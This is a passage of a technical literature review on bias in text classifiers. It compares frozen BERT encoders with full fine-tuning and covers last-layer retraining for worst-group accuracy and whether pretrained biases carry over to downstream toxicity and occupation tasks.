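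These accuracies can't be compared with Chuang and Mroueh's results because the two studies use different datasets, although the data come from the same source and the setup is the same. About 55% of the comments mentioning Black people in Du and colleagues' training set are toxic, compared with 18.8% in the Fair Mixup experiment.

### A larger head on the same BERT

Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, kept BERT's weights frozen and varied the trainable part. The task was again to predict toxicity, with 269,038 training comments, and they compared comments that mention Muslims with all others.

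The comparison covered three designs. The first was a linear head on BERT's pooled vector, with one or two thousand weights. The second added hidden layers of 768 and 128 units, for roughly 690,000 weights. The third kept the linear head and inserted 4, 8 or 10 trigger tokens into every comment. Trigger tokens are artificial tokens with trainable input vectors, so ten of them add 7,680 weights. Because BERT's attention mixes them with the real words, the pooled vector changes during training even though BERT's weights do not. This design therefore can't use stored vectors, and every training step needs a forward and a backward pass through the encoder.

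Their fairness method, Fair-IJ, edits the finished classifier. It estimates how the gap $M$ would change if a given training comment had been absent, then adjusts the trained weights $\theta$ as if the most harmful comments had been left out. With $g_n$ for the gradient of the loss on comment $n$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the influence of a comment and the edited weights are

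$$I_n = -\nabla M^\top H^{-1} g_n, \qquad \theta_{\text{fair}} = \theta + \sum_{n \in D} H^{-1} g_n ,$$

up to a scale factor that they tune on validation data. $D$ holds the comments with the largest positive influence, up to 2,000 of them. $H$ has one row and one column per trainable weight, so a small trainable part makes the calculation much easier, though they also use an approximation that avoids storing $H$.

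The table gives means over five random seeds, with standard deviations for the gaps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so random guessing scores 50%. The equalized odds gap is the sum of the differences between groups in these two rates, not the larger of the two differences.

| Trainable part | Balanced accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap after Fair-IJ | Demographic parity gap after Fair-IJ |
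|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 58.4% | 0.314 ± 0.026 | 0.246 ± 0.011 | 0.125 ± 0.011 | 0.011 ± 0.004 |
| Nonlinear head | 59.3% | 0.326 ± 0.006 | 0.261 ± 0.003 | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 0.008 ± 0.004 |
| 4 trigger tokens | 57.5% | 0.360 ± 0.090 | 0.268 ± 0.037 | 0.102 ± 0.035 | 0.042 ± 0.060 |
| 8 trigger tokens | 58.2% | 0.317 ± 0.060 | 0.254 ± 0.032 | 0.113 ± 0.040 | 0.071 ± 0.069 |
| 10 trigger tokens | 58.3% | 0.348 ± 0.070 | 0.234 ± 0.043 | 0.110 ± 0.045 | 0.089 ± 0.056 |

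All five classifiers perform poorly. The linear head has a balanced accuracy of 58.4%, which means it flags toxic comments only 17 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Its flag rate differs by 25 points between comments that mention Muslims and those that don't, so the mention of a religion affects the flag rate more than toxicity does.

Using a head with several hundred times as many weights as the linear head raised balanced accuracy by less than one point and slightly widened both gaps. After Fair-IJ, the two heads had nearly the same gaps. The linear head was evidently flexible enough to produce a large gap and then lose most of it. Head capacity therefore explains very little of the gap on these vectors, and the explanation has to lie in the vectors, the labels or both.

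I would not extend this to every task, since Raschka's two-layer head on a frozen DistilBERT beat logistic regression by four points on film reviews. Balanced accuracy at a single threshold is also a crude measure when toxic comments are rare, because a classifier trained with the ordinary loss tends to flag too few of them whichever head it has. The pooled vector may also be part of the problem, since Devlin and colleagues warn about using it without fine-tuning.

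Trigger tokens did not improve accuracy either, and they made the gaps vary two to fifteen times as much between seeds. Changing the encoder had a much larger effect. With trigger tokens on T5, a larger pretrained transformer, the equalized odds gap after plain training was between 0.14 and 0.15, less than half the gap with BERT. Balanced accuracy was one or two points higher.

Sattigeri and colleagues made 100 passes over the training data, which took 24 hours. If they had stored the vectors, the two heads would have needed only one pass through the encoder, which would have taken about six minutes at the speed they report for the test comments. This saving would not have applied to the trigger tokens.

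### Whether the rankings carry over

If two methods use the same embeddings and splits, the encoder cannot explain a difference in their results, but tuning still can. When Shen and colleagues reimplemented eight fairness methods in *fairlib*, four did better than their published results, which they attributed to better tuning and model selection.

A ranking of methods is more useful if it stays the same when the head, data or encoder changes. Sattigeri and colleagues' results let us check this for the head, because they also trained both the linear and the nonlinear head with gap regularisation and with a penalty on HGR, another measure of statistical dependence. At the stronger of two penalty settings, the order by demographic parity gap, from smallest to largest, was Fair-IJ, gap regularisation, HGR and plain training with both heads. By equalized odds gap, HGR ranked below plain training,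 again with both heads.

The ranking of methods is much less stable across datasets. Shen and colleagues ran their eight methods on the Moji tweets and on Bias in Bios, and scored each by its distance from an ideal point with the best accuracy and fairness. The rank correlation between the two datasets, calculated from their table, is only 0.24. Balancing the training data ranked seventh on the tweets and first on the biographies. FairSCL, a contrastive method, raised fairness from 61.2 to 87.8 on the tweets but lowered it slightly on the biographies. The available Moji vectors come from DeepMoji, so the encoder probably changed along with the task, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

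*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) offers a cleaner test because it compares debiasing methods on Jigsaw with several encoders. One method balances the groups in the training data, and another the combinations of group and label. For one of three protected attributes, the disparity in false positive rates with BERT was 6.9 after the first method and 8.5 after the second. With RoBERTa, it was 12.3 after the first and 5.1 after the second. The methods also switched order between the encoders for a second attribute, but not for the third. Such disparities are noisy, so a small reversal could be chance, but the difference with RoBERTa is large.

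The erasure methods provide the best evidence of what changes when an encoder is fine-tuned instead of frozen. In Iskander and colleagues' experiment on biographies, IGBP was still the best method after fine-tuning, but INLP lost nearly all of its benefit on RoBERTa. The accuracy lost with Fair-IJ similarly varies between encoders. Reducing the equalized odds gap with trigger tokens lowered balanced accuracy by 1 to 2 points on BERT and by 5 to 7 points on T5, which left T5 close to chance.

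There are good reasons to expect methods that add a penalty to the loss to rank differently under full fine-tuning. With stored vectors, the penalty can only alter how the head uses them. Full fine-tuning lets it reshape the vectors too, so the path between groups that Fair Mixup tries to flatten moves during training. Chuang and Mroueh's results are mildly reassuring, since Fair Mixup also came out ahead on face photographs, where they trained an image network together with the head. Leteno and colleagues compared their fixed-BERT method with rivals that fine-tune BERT on biographies and tweets, and found its overall trade-off comparable to theirs, but this doesn't show whether the rivals would keep their order with a frozen encoder.

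No published study seems to have compared how the same fairness methods rank on the Jigsaw comments with two different frozen encoders and with full fine-tuning. Until one does, a ranking on stored BERT vectors is good evidence about heads trained on those vectors and a reasonable first guess for other encoders and for full fine-tuning.

A ranking based on stored embeddings cannot include methods that act inside the encoder. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) combines changes to the encoder with changes to the task data, on Jigsaw and Bias in Bios. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) studies whether reducing bias in an encoder still helps after someone else fine-tunes it for a new task. Both studies require an encoder whose weights can change, which a file of stored vectors does not provide.

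## Retraining only the last layer to help the worst-served group

A developer who has fine-tuned a classifier on skewed data may not need to retrain the whole model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keep the encoder, discard the head and fit a new one on balanced data, a method they call deep feature reweighting (DFR). Unlike erasure, DFR leaves the feature vectors unchanged.

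They judge the result by worst-group accuracy, here on groups such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. The invented toxicity classifier in the first section has a worst-group accuracy of 75%, which is its accuracy on both the toxic and the harmless comments from group b. Worst-group accuracy measures performance on the worst-served group, not the difference between groups. For example, a classifier that recognises half of the toxic comments in every group has no TPR gap, but its worst-group accuracy is at most 50%.

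### The procedure

For text, DFR works as follows:

1. Fine-tune all of BERT-base and its linear head on the skewed training set, without using group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues made five passes over the data.
2. Freeze the encoder, discard the head, and store the vector that the head used to receive for each text in a separate validation set.
3. Keep every validation text from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
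4. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then fit a logistic regression with an added penalty $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, which sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different random draws, ten times in all, and average the weights.

The second stage has only one setting to tune, the penalty strength $\lambda$.

The encoder frozen in step 2 has already been trained on the full set of labelled texts, which changed its vectors to suit the task. DFR results therefore do not show how well a balanced head would do on a DistilBERT or BERT encoder straight from pretraining.

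### Results on comments and sentence pairs

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on two text datasets. In their version of CivilComments, eight identity labels and two toxicity labels define 16 overlapping groups. About 16% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of those that don't.

In MultiNLI, the MNLI task from the first section, the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "never", rather than a social group. In the training data, 76% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest, so a classifier can use the negation as a shortcut. It then tends to fail on the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first.

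The comparison includes group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), a standard form of group-robust training. Group DRO trains the whole network to minimise the highest group loss instead of the average loss. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Group labels needed for | CivilComments: average | CivilComments: worst group | MultiNLI: average | MultiNLI: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
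| Ordinary | Nothing | 92.1 | 55.6 | 82.8 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 88.9 | 69.9 | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| DFR on validation data | Validation data | 87.2 | 70.1 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| DFR on training data | Training and validation data | 92.0 | 58.0 | 82.5 | 71.5 |

DFR on validation data matches group DRO on the comments and comes within three points of it on the sentence pairs, using far fewer group labels. On the comments, it lowers average accuracy by about five points, and the classifier still gets three in ten of the worst-served group's comments wrong.

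### What a repaired head shows

Retraining the last layer leaves the encoder unchanged, so the gain of 14.5 points on CivilComments must come from the new head. The encoder's vectors must already have held the useful information in a form that a linear head could use, and the old head must have weighted it badly. One head that does well on new texts is enough to show this, but better features may still be possible, and the encoder may have biases that remain even with a balanced target dataset.

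On CivilComments, though, bad weighting may have little to do with identity. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, compared with about half in a balanced set. In a logistic regression, this change multiplies the predicted odds of toxicity by roughly 7.8, so a comment that the old head scored at 11% now reaches the 50% threshold. The new head would flag more toxic comments in every group, and wrongly flag more harmless ones, even if it gave each identity term the same weight as before.

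That explanation doesn't apply to MultiNLI, where the three classes are already the same size. The 8.8-point gain there is better evidence that the new head relies less on the shortcut.

### Whether robust training improves the features

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to measure feature quality in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained BERT in several ways, refitted every head by the same procedure, and compared worst-group accuracy before and after. If group-robust training produced better features, its advantage should remain after the refitting.

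They merged the eight identities into one attribute, leaving four groups on CivilComments, so the scores are not comparable with those above. "Stopped early" means they kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Training of the whole model | CivilComments: own head | CivilComments: refitted head | MultiNLI: own head | MultiNLI: refitted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
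| Ordinary | 61.0 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 72.6 |
| Class-balanced, stopped early | 78.9 | 76.9 | – | – |
| Group DRO | 70.6 | 80.2 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 80.4 | 77.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |

Refitting the heads shrinks the difference between the models on the comments from up to 19 points to about three, and leaves a difference of less than two points on MultiNLI. The advantage of group-robust training on these datasets therefore comes almost entirely from the head. Refitting lowered the score of the early-stopped group DRO model on the comments, so the score with a refitted head is only a lower limit on what the features allow.

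The class-balanced row also supports the suspicion about CivilComments. Class-balanced training used no identity labels in its loss, yet it reached 78.9%, the same as ordinary training followed by DFR. However, group labels were used to help decide when to stop training.

### How much the pretrained encoder matters

On MultiNLI, the choice of encoder mattered more than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues compared BERT with DeBERTa, a later encoder of the same general kind, and also fitted balanced heads on encoders they had not fine-tuned. They measured worst-group accuracy, for which random guessing would score about 33%.

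| Encoder | Untouched, balanced head | Fine-tuned, own head | Fine-tuned, balanced head |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| BERT-large | 34.4 | 70.6 | 76.6 |
| DeBERTa-base | 58.5 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 61.8 | 81.2 | 84.8 |

DeBERTa-base with its original head does better than BERT-base with any of the remedies in the earlier tables. Pretraining is essential, since a BERT-base that started from random weights reached only 45.4% after fine-tuning and DFR. A multilingual version pretrained on Wikipedia reached 72%, close to the English version.

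The column for untouched encoders is closest to the small-head design, and there a balanced head on BERT barely beats guessing. Most of the information DFR used came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the shortcut easier to detect, as the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe for negation on BERT-base rose from 69.9% to 83.6%. Leakage and worst-group accuracy on the main task rose together, which is another reason not to treat leakage as a measure of harm.

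Untouched encoders did much better on images. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a balanced head on a network trained only on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. It reached 88.7% at telling waterbirds from landbirds, compared with 92.9% with fine-tuning. The gap was larger on hair colour, at 73.1% compared with 88.3%. How much worse an untouched encoder does seems to depend on how closely its pretraining matches the task. Toxicity detection classifies single texts, so it may suit an untouched BERT better than MultiNLI does, but Izmailov and colleagues did not run this comparison on CivilComments.

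### Class balance and model size

Class balancing needs no group labels, so it is attractive when nobody has recorded which identities a comment mentions. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the balancing method matters a great deal, though they fine-tuned every weight rather than freezing the encoder.

LaBonte and colleagues compared discarding texts from the larger class, drawing texts from the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class more weight in the loss. The last two are equivalent on average. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy with either of these two methods fell sharply during long training, until it was no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting, because the model repeatedly sees the few texts in the smaller class's minority group.

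Combining discarding with resampling worked best on the comments. Discarding harmless comments until there were three for every toxic one, then sampling the two classes equally often, gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%. Choosing the ratio by accuracy on the worse class, without any group labels, led to the same setting. Discarding data is risky when the larger class contains a small minority group, because that group shrinks too, as happened with the bird images.

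Larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. With no balancing or the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse, most severely on CivilComments. Even with suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once BERT was large enough to fit the training data perfectly. On MultiNLI, none of the five BERT sizes fitted the data perfectly, and worst-group accuracy rose strongly with size. Anyone who compares encoders without considering class balance could therefore mistake a training problem for a property of the larger encoder.

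LaBonte and colleagues also found that, within each class, the minority group's feature vectors usually varied more along their main direction than the majority's, even after class balancing. On CivilComments, the class where this difference was greater also had the larger accuracy gap in every run. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the head may not cause the whole disparity.

### When retraining the last layer does not help

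Some earlier work reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as skewed as the training data. If so, retraining would have some benefit beyond balancing the data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 1:20 to 1:1 in both the training and held-out data. To keep the comparison fair, they added the held-out data to the training set of the ordinary models.

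Retraining the last layer significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and lowered it when the held-out data were worse balanced. On CivilComments, a retrained head scored about the same as a whole model trained at the same ratio. With the datasets' original proportions and no balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by no more than one standard deviation.

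Class-balanced retraining failed most clearly on MultiNLI, where ordinary training beat every version of it. The classes in MultiNLI are already equal, so class balancing has nothing to correct. Kirichenko and colleagues' results show that balancing the groups can still help there, but an exactly equal mix is not necessarily best. Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy decline as the ratio approached 1 to 1.

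Their results also explain automatic feature reweighting, a method that retrains the head without group labels. It weights each held-out text in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the old model gave the correct label and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the weighting. Texts the old model got wrong count for more, and many of these come from minority groups, so the weighting balances the groups indirectly.

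When a poor choice of class balancing had damaged a model, retraining the head with class balancing did restore it to about the level of the best class-balanced model. Much of the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues observed must therefore also come from the head.

### A result that looks like a frozen encoder

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, report that they used pretrained BERT on CivilComments without any fine-tuning. They also report a worst-group accuracy of 72.5%. Their set-up does not support the conclusion that an encoder without fine-tuning can match the best fine-tuned ones, although the two statements together suggest it.

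The untouched BERT only supplies vectors to a one-layer classifier that guesses a group attribute $\hat s$ for each comment, such as whether it mentions an identity. That classifier minimises

$$H(y, \hat s) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{train}(y \mid \hat s)\,\|\,P_{comp}(y \mid \hat s)\big).$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is low when the guess tracks the toxicity label $y$. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to reward guesses whose relation to toxicity differs between the training data and a comparison dataset. The link between identity mentions and toxicity can vary between datasets, while genuine signs of toxicity should indicate it equally well in both.

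A separate stage then uses the guessed groups to train the final classifier with LISA, a method that blends pairs of examples. Han and Zou take the architecture and settings for this stage from LISA and do not say that the encoder is frozen. LISA scores 72.5% with the guessed groups, almost the same as the 72.6% it scores with the true group labels. However, the 72.5% depends on stopping training at the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with true group labels. Without that, the score is 67.6%.

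A single layer trained on frozen BERT vectors identified over 80% of the comments in the minority groups. This shows leakage of group membership, not how well the layer classifies toxicity.

### When no balanced head closes the gap

A failed retraining is weaker evidence about the vectors than a successful one. The vectors may lack the needed information, but the head may also be too simple to extract it, or the balanced dataset may be too small or unsuitable.

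In Kirichenko and colleagues' first table, a head refitted on balanced training comments reached 58.0% accuracy in the worst group, while one refitted on held-out comments reached 70.1% with the same encoder. The first result alone would have wrongly suggested that the features were inadequate. The encoder had probably fitted its training comments so closely that a head could separate them without learning what distinguishes new ones.

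A further experiment, in which another encoder was trained without the minority groups, fits this explanation. That encoder scored only 8.4% in the worst group with its own head, but 66.5% with a new head fitted on balanced training data that included the minority comments left out of the encoder's training. An untouched encoder avoids the problem because it was not trained on any labels.

The 37.4% for untouched BERT-base on MultiNLI is harder to interpret. The smallest validation group has 613 sentence pairs, so a balanced set has 3,678 pairs for fitting the linear head's 2,307 weights. The head also receives only the pooler's output, which Devlin and colleagues warned about. Peters and colleagues' results with a large head suggest that frozen BERT-base's token vectors hold most of the information the task requires on average, though not necessarily for the worst group. Pooling, the linear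 head and the small balanced set could each explain part of the failure.

Separating these explanations requires varying the head and the amount of data together. A researcher would fit a linear head and a larger one on increasing numbers of balanced texts that the encoder has not trained on, and plot worst-group accuracy on new texts:

- If the linear head is still improving at the largest size, it needs more data.
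- If it has levelled off well below the larger head, it is too weak.
- If both have levelled off at a low score, but full fine-tuning on the same texts does much better, the pooled vectors probably lack information that the texts contain. Repeating the test with token vectors would show whether pooling discarded it.
- If full fine-tuning levels off at the same low score, the limit may be in the texts or the labels.

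The fine-tuned comparison needs its own curve, because a balanced set large enough to train a head can be too small to train a whole network. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced bird images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer.

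## Planted biases: freezing the encoder compared with full fine-tuning

A pretrained encoder can carry associations that the target data do not contain. Full fine-tuning may overwrite them, but a frozen encoder keeps them, so only the head can compensate. This is hard to test on BERT because nobody knows exactly which associations it learned in pretraining. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* by planting a bias themselves. They compared freezing and full fine-tuning directly, but they used images and convolutional networks, so their results apply to text encoders only by analogy.

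### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, where 118 of the 1,000 classes are dogs, and left the labels unchanged. They trained one ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on the altered dataset and another on the original as a control.

They then adapted both networks to other datasets, such as CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 small training pictures show ten kinds of animals and vehicles. None of the new training pictures contained the square. In one version, they replaced the last layer and trained only the replacement, which amounts to a frozen encoder with a linear head. In the other, they trained every layer.

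Their measure comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a trigger in the training data to control the model later. For a classifier $C$ and a function $T$ that adds the square to a picture, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = P\big(C(T(x)) \neq y \mid C(x) = y\big),$$

the share of correctly classified pictures that the classifier gets wrong once they carry the square. If it classifies 900 test pictures correctly and the square makes 180 of them wrong, the rate is 20%. A square can also cause errors just by covering part of a picture, so the bias shows up as the difference from the control network.

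With a frozen encoder, the network pretrained on the altered dogs was consistently more sensitive to the square than the control. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but did not remove it. On CIFAR-10, the other architectures tested were less affected by the square than ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning, but not with a frozen encoder.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to pictures of all classes in the target training data. This worked under full fine-tuning, but some of the bias remained when the encoder was frozen.

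### Why the square survives

To explain why a bias persists, Salman and colleagues use much the same argument that Kumar and colleagues used for distorted features. A linear classifier's weights $w$ start at the values learned from the source data, and each gradient update adds a multiple of a target input. Training can therefore change $w$ only within the span of these inputs (the set of all their weighted sums), so the classifier stays as sensitive as before to any direction $u$ at right angles to all of them. Such directions always exist if there are fewer target examples than input dimensions.

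This argument is about old weights that continue training, so it does not cover a frozen encoder with a new head. Suppose the encoder computes $z = Bx$ and the new head has weights $v$. Adding the pattern $u$ to an input changes the score by $v \cdot Bu$. The updates to $v$ stay in the span of the target feature vectors, the same kind of restriction that preserves a bias in old weights. If $Bu$ is at right angles to all of those vectors and $v$ starts at zero, the head gives the pattern no weight.

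With a frozen encoder, the sensitivity must therefore come from the features. If the encoder has learned to associate the square with dogs, the square may activate some of the same features as fur. A head that relies on those features to tell animals from vehicles will also respond to the square.

An invented example with one feature reproduces the main results. Let $x_1$ be a fur signal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x_2$ be 2 if the square is present and 0 if not. The pretrained encoder computes $z = x_1 + x_2$. For the target task, the head predicts $x_1$ by multiplying $z$ by a weight $v$ and adding a constant. The table shows how much adding the square changes the prediction after training with squared error from $v = 0$ with very small steps.

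| Square in the target data | Encoder frozen | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| In a random half of the examples | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the square never appears in the data, a head on the frozen encoder learns $v = 1$ and passes on the square's full effect. Under full fine-tuning, the encoder's weight on fur grows to 1.27 and the head learns $v = 0.79$, but the weight on the square stays at 1 because nothing in the data changes it. If the square appears at random, full fine-tuning reduces its weight to zero. With the encoder frozen, training can only shrink $v$ to 0.5, which halves the square's effect and weakens the response to fur.

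If a second feature contained $x_2$ alone and the square appeared in half of the examples, the head could learn weights of 1 and −1 and subtract the square exactly. So a frozen encoder does not make a bias permanent, as the results on retraining the last layer also showed.

### Gender and age in photographs of faces

The yellow square is artificial, so Salman and colleagues repeated the test with gender on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task was to tell young faces from old ones. In the skewed source set, 4,000 of the 5,000 young faces were women's and 4,000 of the 5,000 old faces were men's. A control set had 2,500 faces of each combination of age and gender.

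They then trained each network on 10,000 new faces, half young and half old. Women made up all of the faces in one version, 80% in another, and half in a third. Gender could not help predict age in any version. The networks first trained on the skewed source set were still more sensitive to gender than the controls in all three, whether or not the encoder was frozen.

Balancing the target data removed the yellow square's effect under full fine-tuning but not the effect of gender, which limits what we can conclude from the square. A square is a separate object that a network can learn to ignore. The visual signs of age and gender overlap, so the network may need more data or longer training to separate them.

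Biases that nobody planted also carried over. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and a network trained on it tends to predict that class when a picture contains a chain-like pattern. CIFAR-10 has no fences, but when Salman and colleagues laid the pattern over its test pictures, the predictions of transferred networks shifted heavily towards particular classes, whether or not the encoder was frozen. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected.

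Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic about full fine-tuning in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one network to classify gender and three control networks to detect hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 faces for each of 11 other attributes and compared false positive rates for women and men. Starting from the gender network gave a larger gap than starting from any control for only four of the 11 attributes.

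The starting network mattered more when an attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data, was harder to see than gender, or had few training examples. The network's influence on the gap disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Wang and Russakovsky also reduced an inherited bias by adjusting the target data. In one case, shifting the correlation with gender from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half with no loss of performance.

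They suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow square results but not the face results, where the bias also survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. Architecture may also matter. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023), a larger ResNet kept its gender associations, while a ResNet-18 mostly took on those of the new dataset. By contrast, ResNet-18 retained the yellow square bias more than other networks did.

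### Text classifiers with every weight trained

On text, Steed and colleagues found much less evidence that bias carries over. They trained all of RoBERTa's weights, so their results do not directly apply to frozen encoders.

For occupations, they measured upstream bias with sentences such as "she is a surgeon". The score is

$$\log\frac{p_{she}}{\pi_{she}} - \log\frac{p_{he}}{\pi_{he}} ,$$

where $p$ is the probability the pretrained model gives the sentence with that pronoun, and $\pi$ is the same probability with the occupation hidden. A positive score means that naming the occupation favours "she". They then changed this bias by subtracting varying amounts of the gender direction from the word embeddings before fine-tuning. Even at 50 times the standard strength, the gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the unmodified model. Surgeons described as "he" were still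 1.3 times as likely to be recognised as surgeons described as "she".

Their other task was to detect toxicity in about 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. To measure upstream bias, they had RoBERTa complete sentences such as "gay people are …" and scored how negative the suggested words were. The downstream disparity was how often the finished classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments containing each of 50 identity terms. The regressions below predict downstream disparity from upstream bias, with and without a control for the target data. Depending on the task, the control is the share of women in each occupation or the share of each identity term's mentions that are toxic.

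| Unmodified pretrained RoBERTa | Occupations | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of upstream bias with downstream disparity | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Coefficient on upstream bias, no control | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Coefficient on upstream bias, with control | −0.07 | 0.59 |
| Variance explained, no control | 3% | 7% |
| Variance explained, with control | 50% | 30% |

Steed and colleagues conclude that the target data explain most of the link between upstream bias and downstream disparity. This is convincing for occupations, where the coefficient on upstream bias changes sign once they add the control. For toxicity, the coefficient barely changes. The target data explain more of the variance there, but upstream bias still predicts part of the disparity that the target data do not.

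Another experiment by Steed and colleagues looks more like the yellow square case. When they removed every training comment that mentioned an identity term, the pretrained model's disparities still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones. Without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09. Pretrained RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic, an association they suspect it learned from the web. Full fine-tuning did not overwrite this association because the target data no longer contained anything that contradicted it.

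The same would probably happen with a frozen encoder. If the vector for "gay" resembles the vectors for insults, a head that learns to detect insults will flag it too. Full fine-tuning on harmless comments containing the word could move its vector, but a head on a frozen encoder could only use whatever difference already exists between the vectors.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the study with a fully fine-tuned BERT-base. Again, changing the pretrained weights had little effect on the disparities, and balancing the pronouns within occupations did not help. Baksi and colleagues then looked for words whose BERT vectors were close to those of "he" or "she" and removed the top 75 from the biographies, which reduced the gap in every occupation. Words other than pronouns are therefore an important source of the gap in a fine-tuned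 BERT, as De-Arteaga and colleagues' experiments suggested for simpler classifiers.

### Whether upstream bias predicts downstream disparity

If upstream bias predicts so little only because fine-tuning overwrites it, it should predict well when the features are frozen. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) kept their word embeddings frozen while training the classifiers in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, so their results provide a test.

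They measured upstream bias with WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test. For the vector of a word $w$ and two word lists $A$ and $B$, such as male and female terms, it starts from

$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b) .$$

WEAT then compares these scores between two other lists, such as career and family words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made the embeddings more or less biased in many steps. At each step they trained a system for hate speech detection or coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and measured its gaps in precision and recall.

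Across hundreds of models, WEAT had no consistent relationship with performance gaps. It had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps in English coreference when the embeddings were word2vec, but none when they were fastText. For hate speech in English, the sign of the correlation for recall depended on the method used to change the embeddings. In Spanish, no overall correlation was positive.

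Overwriting cannot explain these results. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) lists the paper among studies of fine-tuned models, which hides its relevance to the frozen design. The listed paper still does not test BERT with a small head, because its embeddings gave each word the same vector in every context and the networks on top were much larger than one or two dense layers.

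Like leakage, upstream measures describe only the vectors, but the gap also depends on the weights that the head learns from the target data.

A mismatch between the upstream and downstream measures can weaken the correlation further. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) re-analysed Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiment, using words from the downstream tests to measure upstream bias. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even when WEAT was zero, the coreference system's F1 score differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an upstream measure that had correlated strongly with downstream gaps explained only 2.5% of their variance when it was computed on a different dataset.

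In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned each of 19 pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on two toxicity datasets. They compared the variation between groups in the pretrained models with the variation in the fine-tuned ones. Seven of the 12 correlations between the two were negative. With 19 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and only one did (0.73, for race).

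Cao and colleagues then replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one upstream measure with toxic and non-toxic ones. All six of its correlations with the toxicity results rose, to between 0.04 and 0.49. Matching the words more closely to the task seems to help, but the sample is too small to tell how much. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of 19 models would fail to detect it about 60% of the time.

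More recent work has the same difficulty. Hosseinpour's master's thesis from April 2026, *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, compared seven encoders before and after fine-tuning on the Jigsaw comments. One embedding measure correlated with the gap in false positive rates between comments mentioning men and those mentioning women, but only when measured after fine-tuning. With seven encoders, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation for the pretrained encoders.

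Upstream scores themselves can also be hard to interpret. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its literature review that debiasing methods that improve a model's scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs may also change how well it models language. A lower bias score may therefore partly reflect a worse language model.

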